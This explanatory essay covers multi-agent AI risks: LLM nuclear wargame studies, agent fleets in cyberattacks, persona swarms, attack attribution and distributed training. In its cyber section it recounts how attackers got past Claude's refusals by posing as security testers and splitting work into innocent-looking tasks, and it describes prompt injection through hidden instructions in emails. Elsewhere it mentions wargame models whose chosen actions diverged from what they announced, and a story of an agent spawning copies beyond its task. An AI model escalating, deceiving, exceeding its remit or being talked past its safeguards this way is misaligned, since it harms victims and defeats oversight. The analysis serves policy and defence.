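Military AI could create a similar loop between countries. Suppose one country's patrol drones stray close to a border. The other country's warning system rates an attack as more likely and recommends moving missiles forward. The first country's system detects the missiles and recommends putting aircraft on alert, which the second country's system counts as further evidence of an attack. In this process, which strategists call inadvertent escalation, each step could be a reasonable precaution, and neither government has to want a war.

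As with errors in a network, a small change in how strongly each side reacts can decide the outcome. If each response is 90% as forceful as the move before it, the exchange fades. If each is 110% as forceful, the 20th response will be nearly seven times as forceful as the original move. Governments can't measure force this precisely, but they do decide how strongly their systems should respond to a threat.

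An essay on interacting AI agents from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how two states' agents might escalate a conflict in cyberspace. One state's agent learns that more aggressive attacks break into networks faster. The other's learns that active defence protects its network better than waiting for the next attack. Without human oversight, both keep escalating until the attacks have consequences outside cyberspace. SIPRI presents this as a possibility and reports no cases of agents behaving this way.

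SIPRI (2025) warns that AI systems that push leaders to react faster in a nuclear crisis may increase the risk of miscalculation. But the same systems could reduce the time needed to detect a threat and coordinate a response, which might leave leaders more time to think. The effect depends on whether governments use the time they save to deliberate or to act sooner.

Another SIPRI publication warns that opaque recommendations can bias decision-makers towards acting. It also warns about autonomous systems that could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. Such systems could undermine strategic stability even if their owner never meant to use them that way, because a country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a reason to fire early.

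### Language models as national leaders

Nobody has seen two advanced military AIs manage a real crisis against each other, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, five models each controlled eight nations that began on neutral terms. All five models escalated to some degree, even when peaceful options were available.

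In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and each model played one game against itself.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement, without seeing the other's choice. The models could choose from thirty actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would make the action more extreme. Only the side that had the accident was told it wasn't deliberate.

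At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike or went further. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent became less aggressive only about 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Accidents occurred in 86% of games, which isn't surprising given how many opportunities there were. At a 5% accident rate per action, a game with 20 nuclear-level actions has a 64% chance of at least one accident.

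The models were also bad at predicting sudden changes in each other's behaviour. GPT-5.2 was cautious when there was no deadline and lost every such game against another model. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons or something stronger in every game and won 75% of them. In two of those games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Games between copies of the same model could also escalate. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and displays.

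The rules probably explain a lot of this aggression. The side that escalated further each turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also ran only 21 games and had no human players for comparison, so we can't use the 95% figure to estimate how often these models would recommend nuclear strikes to a real government.

Models looked more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI. The study asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose actual use in less than 2%.

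These results are less contradictory than they seem. Payne counted a game as nuclear if either side used a nuclear weapon at any point, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Repetition might therefore explain much of the difference, and the rules and the pressure of a continuing crisis might explain the rest. Even a model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike may be dangerous if governments consult it at every step of a long crisis.

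Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

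Consistent answers aren't necessarily safe, however. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often. The study is limited because each scenario was a single multiple-choice question and no human experts answered the same questions. In a smaller test that let models reject all the options, they did so in 19% of escalation answers, mostly to combine options or attach conditions to them.

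A change unrelated to strategy, such as the language used, can also alter a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a country without nuclear weapons, where launching always won and the victim couldn't retaliate. When the nuclear-armed country was about to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of English runs but never in Japanese ones. Five of the other models recommended it in most runs in either language, and four of those nearly always did.

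In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet to reason in English or Japanese. The model launched 93% of the time in English and 37% in Japanese. The game was deliberately amoral and made launching the winning move, so these rates are weak evidence of how the model would act in a real crisis. But the results suggest that a government could misjudge a rival's system even if it had tested the same model, because the rival might be using it in another language.

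Few of these studies show whether people would have done better. One exception, which Jensen and colleagues cite, is a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Developers have since released stronger models to replace most of those tested. I think the simulations are good evidence that models' advice in a crisis can be unstable and hard for rivals to predict, but weak evidence of how often AI would start a war.

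### Pauses, limits and human control

The flash crash is also a reason for optimism, because a five-second pause helped stop it. AI companies already use similar circuit breakers, which call for human intervention when an agent crosses some threshold. But according to SIPRI's essay, these usually cover only one company's agents, and no framework requires or enables companies to test how their agents interact with those of other companies. The essay proposes neutral test environments where models from different companies can interact.

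No one can pause two rival militaries at once the way an exchange can pause trading. A navy that switches off its automated defences for five minutes is safer only if the other navy does the same. Countries could agree on such pauses in advance, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

Limits on how strongly a system responds are easier for one country to adopt alone. If one side always answers with 120% of the force it faces and the other with 80%, each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the conflict gradually fades. One country's restraint can therefore be enough to prevent a spiral. But a rival may take advantage of that restraint, as happened to GPT-5.2 in the games without deadlines.

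Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of agents and underlying models, so that one flaw is less likely to affect them all. But differences between agents can also cause failures. The two drivers in their example blocked the emergency vehicle because they had learned different rules. It is probably safest to combine different models with shared rules about how to interact. Rival countries may already have different models, but they lack shared rules.

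The strongest reassurance about nuclear war is that people still decide whether to launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If they keep to this, a software error or an escalation spiral between two AI systems can't directly launch a nuclear missile.

AI could shape the crisis that leads to a nuclear launch even if humans control the launch itself. Leaders may rely on AI for information about what the enemy is doing and for their list of options. Automated systems could also escalate a conventional or cyber conflict until leaders face a nuclear decision that would not otherwise have arisen. But AI might also help. Hammond and colleagues note that a reliable system could consider more possible outcomes than a person and avoid some of the misjudgements that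 make human conflicts worse.

The pledges on nuclear weapons don't extend to other weapons, and countries have made little progress on rules for those. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries didn't commit to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

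The United States is organising its forces to use more autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services and open in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Two months after the proposal, officials issued a memo with deadlines for setting up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

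The command could therefore be running before the UN talks are due to finish in 2028. It might make escalation less likely if it sets common limits on what autonomous systems may do without approval, since the separate services could otherwise choose incompatible ones. But a commander can't predict from American limits alone how a Chinese or Russian system will respond. For that, the countries would have to tell each other which actions their systems treat as an attack, and have people ready to answer the phone when one of those systems makes a mistake.

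## How fleets of agents change misuse and the tracing of attacks

A fleet of AI agents, meaning many agents that work for one person or group, lets attackers do more and can make them harder to identify. Most responses to an attack, including arrests, lawsuits, sanctions and calls between rival governments, help only if the victim knows who was responsible.

### What a fleet gives an attacker

Large operations used to need many people. A spy agency that wanted to break into 30 organisations had to find and train skilled hackers, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. AI agents can do this work instead. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that doctors rarely poison people because the long training that teaches them how also gives them a moral code. AI offers the ability without that training, so the few people who want to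 poison someone no longer need years of study or help from an expert who might report them.

A fleet can also make many attempts at once. Suppose one organisation in 200 has left a serious weakness exposed to the internet. A hacker who spends a week on each target will need nearly four years, on average, to find one. A fleet that examines 1,000 organisations at the same time will find about five. This puts small organisations at greater risk if they were safe because they weren't worth a week of a hacker's time.

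An orchestrator can also split an attack into tasks that each look harmless. Security staff routinely scan their own networks and check whether old passwords still work, so an agent that receives only one such task may be unable to tell whether it is helping to defend a company or attack it. AI companies have the same problem if they check each request for misuse without looking at how the requests fit together.

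### A spying campaign run mostly by agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that showed all three advantages. The company detected it in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

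People chose the targets and approved a few important decisions, such as which data to steal. An orchestrator built around Claude divided the rest of the work among other Claude instances. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second. In one example, 1 to 4 hours of work by Claude needed 2 to 10 minutes of a person's time. In another, 2 to 6 hours needed 5 to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one person could in principle supervise about 20 break-ins at once.

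Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The attackers got around this training by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms and describing the attacks as defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Passwords are quicker to check than stolen documents, so fleets will probably save more labour in breaking in than in analysing what they find. The case is limited as evidence because the account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and could see only what the attackers did with it.

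Anthropic has since written that it will become harder to judge how dangerous users are from their requests to a model. It expects the software they build around the model to be a better guide. A company that wants to detect fleets of agents will therefore have to look for patterns across many conversations and accounts.

### The rise in attacks in 2026

A year after the spying campaign, it was still unclear whether such attacks would become common. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on November 24, describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers had combined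 security-testing software with cheap open models, or with commercial model access bought from illegal resellers.

The NCSC judged that agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Agents also make a lot of noise on a network, so defenders can notice them easily, although future tools may be quieter. These findings match an earlier NCSC forecast that AI would mainly increase the volume and impact of familiar attacks up to 2027.

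Familiar attacks can do much more harm if they become cheaper. If an attack costs a tenth as much, the same budget pays for ten times as many, and some targets become worth attacking for the first time. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked an agent to find a way in, without advising it how. The agent succeeded in 90 minutes. CrowdStrike, the security company that studied the attack, is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let agents decide how to break in.

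The NCSC's reassurance may also be temporary. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. On December 1, the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". This is consistent with what it wrote a week earlier, because attackers don't need new methods while the old ones still work.

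Artex, the best-known of the new tools, can turn almost any language model into a team of hacking agents. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some attackers who used it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the FBI's alert, lists two large cases. In one, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, a break-in affecting users of a cloud backup service led to attempts to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream customers.

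Artex's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but other people had already made copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the removal, which suggests that withdrawing a popular tool achieves very little, although some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers rather than attackers.

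### AI personas in politics

A fleet can imitate a team of hackers or a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal across several platforms while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision, so one person could run thousands of them. Older bots were often easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time, but each agent in a swarm could have its own habits and slang.

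A swarm of AI personas exploits people's habit of judging an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. That habit is reasonable if the others made up their minds independently, but a thousand personas run by one operator are a single source.

Real campaigns have had much smaller measured effects than this danger might suggest. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and the researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and slow pace of relying on people. They also note that the agency may have wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout would not fully capture.

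Lower costs would not have been enough in 2016, though, if the extra posts had reached only the same 1% of users. A swarm would also have to gain acceptance in communities that the Russian accounts never reached. Large effects on elections are still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues explain how a swarm might enter those communities, but they present the harms to democracy as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, likewise describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

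Some of the harms don't depend on changing anyone's mind about politics. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist until she gives up her work. Operators can also write for AI systems instead of people. One pro-Russian network copied its articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies would collect them as training data. Some operators may not mind being found out, because people who learn that a crowd was fake may start to doubt real ones. For those operators, exposure would be a weak punishment, even when investigators name the right culprit.

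### Three questions for an investigator

To attribute an attack, investigators have to find out which system acted, who directed it, and which state or company should answer for it. A mistake on any of these can make the attribution wrong. If investigators have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, given that they got the previous ones right, they will get all three right about 73% of the time. If that chance falls to 60%, they will do so only about 22% of the time.

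Investigators have often identified attackers by their software, since groups tend to reuse what they have written. Johnson reports that attackers increasingly build new software for every attack, which leaves no familiar signature. Other attackers use tools anyone can download, so they all leave the same signature. Copies of a model also behave alike no matter who runs them, which makes attackers harder to tell apart. When a fleet combines several models, each AI provider may see only part of what it did. Internet addresses are weak evidence too. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that cloud companies reassign addresses, so an address an attacker used last month may belong to a harmless business today.

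Even if investigators find the right system, they may blame the wrong person. The provider's records show the reseller if somebody bought access from an illegal reseller, or the victim if somebody stole it. Greig describes an Amazon investigation into groups that stole the digital keys companies use to pay for AI models. The groups used agents running on the stolen accounts to look for more keys.

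Attackers can also hijack someone else's agent. A company's agent may read an email or invoice that contains hidden instructions and then carry them out with the company's permissions. An investigator who traces the action back to the company has found the system that carried it out, but not the attacker responsible.

In some cases, nobody intends an attack. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Investigators could question the people who started those tests, but they would have no one to question if a system spread without a human director.

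Which state or company should answer for an attack is partly a political question. The FBI says both criminals and states use Artex, and a government can hire criminals or leave them alone. Artex's developer is Chinese, and Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators have examined. But people all over the world can use the same software and models, so this is weak evidence of where any particular attacker lives.

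According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic attributed the 2025 spying campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company didn't explain in its report how it reached that conclusion. It may have had good reason not to, since publishing the evidence could teach attackers what to hide. But other governments then have to decide whether to trust an American company's word about a Chinese operation.

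Companies also dispute responsibility. Artex's developer denies responsibility for what others did with the tool. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, find that agency, product liability and contract law give only partial guidance when an autonomous system causes harm. They recommend keeping records of what each agent did, what it was allowed to do, and how that permission passed from one agent to another.

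### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, the legal paper that proposed A-corps, uses a story set in 2030 to explore the problem. A man lets Claude improve his slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out a group of small, cheap Qwen agents. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, every company's AI insists it followed the rules, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the connection.

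*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity the law might need. Thin identity connects each action by an AI to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals that the law can reward or punish. The paper argues that thin identity isn't enough, because even careful owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. Similarly, when a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law can punish the employee as well as the company, since the employee was in the best position to prevent it.

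Thin identity, which means linking an agent to the person responsible for it, is already difficult because people who fear being sued have a reason to make their agents hard to trace. Starting another instance of an agent is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

The paper's solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. Each of its official acts would need a secure digital certificate, which its AI manager could let other AIs use for limited purposes. Because the law would require identifiable human owners, the certificate would provide thin identity.

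Thick identity is supposed to develop through competition. An A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AIs need, so its managers would want to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their resources and close. The survivors should behave like single agents, and the threat of damages should influence them even if none of their AIs cares about the law.

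Legal scholars have objected to parts of this approach. Jack Balkin argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans, which would make thick identity unnecessary. Lynn LoPucki wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expects them to be most useful for crime, and he worries that they will move to whichever country regulates them least. *How to Count AIs* replies that governments can require registration for access to computing power and American markets.

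The proposal would help less with deliberate attacks than with accidents and disputes in lawful business. An agent needs a certificate to sign a contract but not to break into a computer, so attackers would not use one. A-corps could still help indirectly. If most legitimate agents had certificates, banks and websites could refuse agents without them, and attackers would have fewer uncertified agents to hide among. But attackers would then have a reason to steal certificates, and an attack that used a stolen one would leave evidence pointing to its owner.

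### Punishing the wrong party

Countries and courts discourage attacks partly by threatening to punish attackers. Suppose a country would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation. If there is a 30% chance that the victim will identify the attacker and retaliate, the expected loss is 15, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If the chance falls to 15%, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and the attack becomes worthwhile.

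Framing weakens deterrence even when attackers are just as likely to face retaliation, because a country that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to hold back. Suppose the country still has a 30% chance of facing retaliation if it attacks, but now also has a 15% chance if it does nothing, because someone may frame it. Attacking adds only 15 percentage points to the risk, or 7.5 units of expected loss, so the attack is worthwhile again.

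Weak attribution therefore favours attackers, along with anyone who wants two rivals to fight. It helps most with spying, theft and sabotage, where attackers gain nothing from being identified. It helps less when a government attacks to force a concession, because the government usually has to tell the victim what it wants, and that tends to reveal who it is. Weak attribution also hinders states that hope to deter sabotage of their AI projects.

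Leaders may even retaliate when there has been no attack. In November 2026, the FBI published its first Artex alert during several days of disruption in the United States, including a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights and problems at large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked any of the outages to the tool, and that several had technical causes. The country could wait for an explanation, but if the same coincidence happened during a military crisis, leaders might feel they had only minutes to respond.

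### Logs and defending fleets

When attackers use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, the provider has logs of what they asked for and when. These logs can make a fleet easier to investigate than a gang of human hackers, whose conversations nobody records. Anthropic used its logs to reconstruct the 2025 campaign in detail and warn the victims. Malpedia, an index of research on malicious software, lists 37 labels for tracked actors under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse.

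Attacks are harder to trace when attackers run open models on their own machines, because they control the logs. An attacker can also use a hosted model in a country that won't cooperate with the victim's police, or spread the work over several providers. Providers could recover some of the evidence by comparing the suspicious activity they see, but they would need rules to protect ordinary customers' privacy.

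Defenders can run their own fleets of agents to search a company's software for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its investigation. These measures don't depend on knowing who the attacker is; for example, repairing a weakness stops both criminals and foreign spies from using it.

For now, the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders. One likely reason is that failed attempts do an attacker little harm, while a single bad change by a defender's agent can shut down a hospital. Johnson reports that widespread repairs to flaws found by AI appear to have partly caused recent American outages. Still, waiting for a person to approve every step may be too slow against an attack that takes three hours. The FBI recommends letting software cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically,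 with people reviewing those decisions afterwards.

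## Whether AI development can still be seen when the hardware is spread out

Investigators can trace an attack only after it has begun. A government that wants earlier warning can watch for the training of dangerous models, because training an advanced model takes a large number of specialised chips. Compute governance, which regulates AI by tracking or limiting chips and computing power, is based on this idea.

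Chips are easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data and software secretly and at almost no cost, but a data centre for training leading models needs a huge building and power supply. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the largest training runs at well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Satellites can photograph a site like that, power companies know how much electricity it draws, and inspectors can count its chips. Very few companies can afford such a site, so a regulator has only a few owners to talk to.

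Several laws set thresholds for AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets rules on transparency and incident reporting above 10^26 FLOP.

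A developer can estimate a training run's total FLOP in advance. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (or weight) for each token of text, 2 to make a prediction and 4 to work out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the European threshold.

The 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that compute thresholds become less effective over time. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies. Raising it lets capable models through, because developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests. The essay also warned that rules for data centres would weaken further if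 developers could split a training run among several sites so that none did enough of the work to fall under the rules.

### Why training used to need one building

During training, chips process a batch of text and calculate a small correction to each of the model's weights. The chips that share the work must then combine their corrections before they start the next batch. At two bytes per weight, the corrections for a model with 70 billion weights total 140 gigabytes. Sending that much data takes about 3 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, which is normal in a modern data centre, and about 3 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

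Training repeats this exchange many thousands of times. Over 100,000 batches, sending the corrections would take about 3 days on the faster connection and about 35 years on the slower one. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 at typical home upload speeds would take about 5,000 years if nobody reduced the traffic. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters.

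Reliability was the other reason to keep the chips together. In conventional training, every chip waits for all the others at each step, so one failure can stop the whole run. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Meta owned the cluster, so it could replace a broken chip and restart. A network of volunteers, any of whom may disconnect at any time, would spend most of its time restarting.

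### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers reduced the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives each group of chips its own copy of a model and its own share of the text. Each group trains its copy for a set number of steps without contacting the others. The groups then average their changes from the version they all started with and use that average to update the shared version. Each group downloads the updated version and starts another round.

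Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and three sites finish a round with 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15. The average change is +0.10. A second optimiser then moves the shared weight in that direction, by an amount that depends partly on which way it moved in earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups trained this way did as well as conventional training while communicating 500 times less. With one exchange every 500 steps, the 3-hour upload on a home connection averages about 22 seconds per step.

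Developers can also shrink each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the largest changes, at low precision, and saved the rest for later rounds, which made the exchanges more than 146 times smaller. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

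Copies that train separately drift apart, so averaging them is less useful than correcting them together. Epoch AI estimates, using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the losses kept growing at the same rate, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the original DiLoCo method also still moves a lot of data when it synchronises and works less well when one participant is slow.

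*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a training method that doesn't wait for slow participants. Once enough groups of chips have reported, a central program merges their updates, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. The others catch up later. The method is useful even to a company that doesn't want to use volunteers' hardware, because large clusters fail often. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips will have a failure about every 13 seconds. In a simulation of that cluster, conventional training did useful work only 40% of the time, even when it could drop failed chips and carry on. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%.

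Google has also tried the method on real hardware. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. That model is small by current standards, but the large companies have their own reasons to make scattered training work, and they publish much of the research that smaller groups use.

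### One owner or many

Kryś and colleagues call multi-site training "distributed" and use "decentralised" for training that has no central coordinator. They argue that policymakers confuse the two. The confusion is understandable because many writers, including those at Epoch AI, use "decentralised" for both. A headline about decentralised training may therefore refer to training by thousands of hobbyists or to training across three Google data centres.

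Companies turn to multi-site training mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would exchange corrections after every batch, as in conventional training, over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable. Light travels that distance in about 24 milliseconds, so with enough cables the whole exchange would take less than a quarter of a second, compared with about 5 seconds to process a batch. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of the buildings.

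NVIDIA has already trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it had achieved in a single data centre.

Multi-site training does little to hide a developer. Each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan would use at least 300 megawatts, and laying cable across several states would require permits. Because training can be split across sites, a regulator should add up the computing power of all of a developer's sites instead of checking each building against a threshold.

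Decentralised training is harder to detect from outside, because a few chips in a university or a spare bedroom don't look like an AI laboratory. But the runs so far have been public, because their organisers needed to recruit strangers and so advertised. Avraham and colleagues put up a public dashboard, and Lidin and colleagues coordinated their participants through a blockchain, a shared public record. Anybody could have watched these runs, but a regulator who objected to one would have had more trouble deciding which participant to contact.

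Thresholds have a weakness that affects both kinds of training. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a large run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a modest job. The developer would still be breaking the law, because the threshold applies to the total, but no one would be able to add it up. Cloud companies could detect this by sharing information about their customers. Kryś and colleagues think work on identity checks and monitoring what customers run is going too slowly.

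Multi-site training helps the largest companies keep growing when the power grid would otherwise hold them back. Decentralised training, by contrast, could bring powerful models within reach of many more people, particularly if the companies that now give away their models stop doing so. Kryś and colleagues add that a network with no coordinator might have no obvious place to switch off the training or the finished model.

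Spreading out the hardware could also have benefits. A hospital or a carmaker might let a model learn from its private data if the data never had to leave the building. Models that many people own together could also limit the power of a handful of companies, which is one remedy for people who fear losing influence as AI takes over the economy.

### How far decentralised runs have come

The table compares five training runs that linked their hardware over the internet. The last column shows how many times more computation Grok 4 used. Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2025.

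| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved groups of chips | 8,000 times more |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 1,700 times more |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open to anyone, about 17 participants at a time | 1,000 times more |
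| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Open to anyone, 330 machines in all | 19,000 times more |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 rented chips in five data centres | 760,000 times more |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these as a finished model. At least 70 participants contributed over the training run, and strangers could join and leave. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which is about the same size and was trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, but it came out in 2023, about three years before Covenant-72B.

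Each participant in the run needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have 160 chips in total, which would fit in a single room.

Pluralis-8B, the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, comes much closer to ordinary people training a model at home. Most of the machines had consumer graphics chips and normal internet connections. The developers cut the model into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held only one of them. The run continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. For the same computing power, it processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster would have.

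No participant in that run ever had the complete model. Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, wants to go further and make it impossible for anyone to extract the weights from the network, so that contributors can earn money from what they built. That would limit theft and uncontrolled copying, but it would also mean that nobody could hand the model over to regulators for inspection, though they could still send it questions.

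Orion-100B has the most parameters, but its developer stopped training it after about two days to save money and presents it as a demonstration that the system works. It processed about 9,000 tokens per second. At that speed, it would have needed nearly four years to train on as much text as Covenant-72B did.

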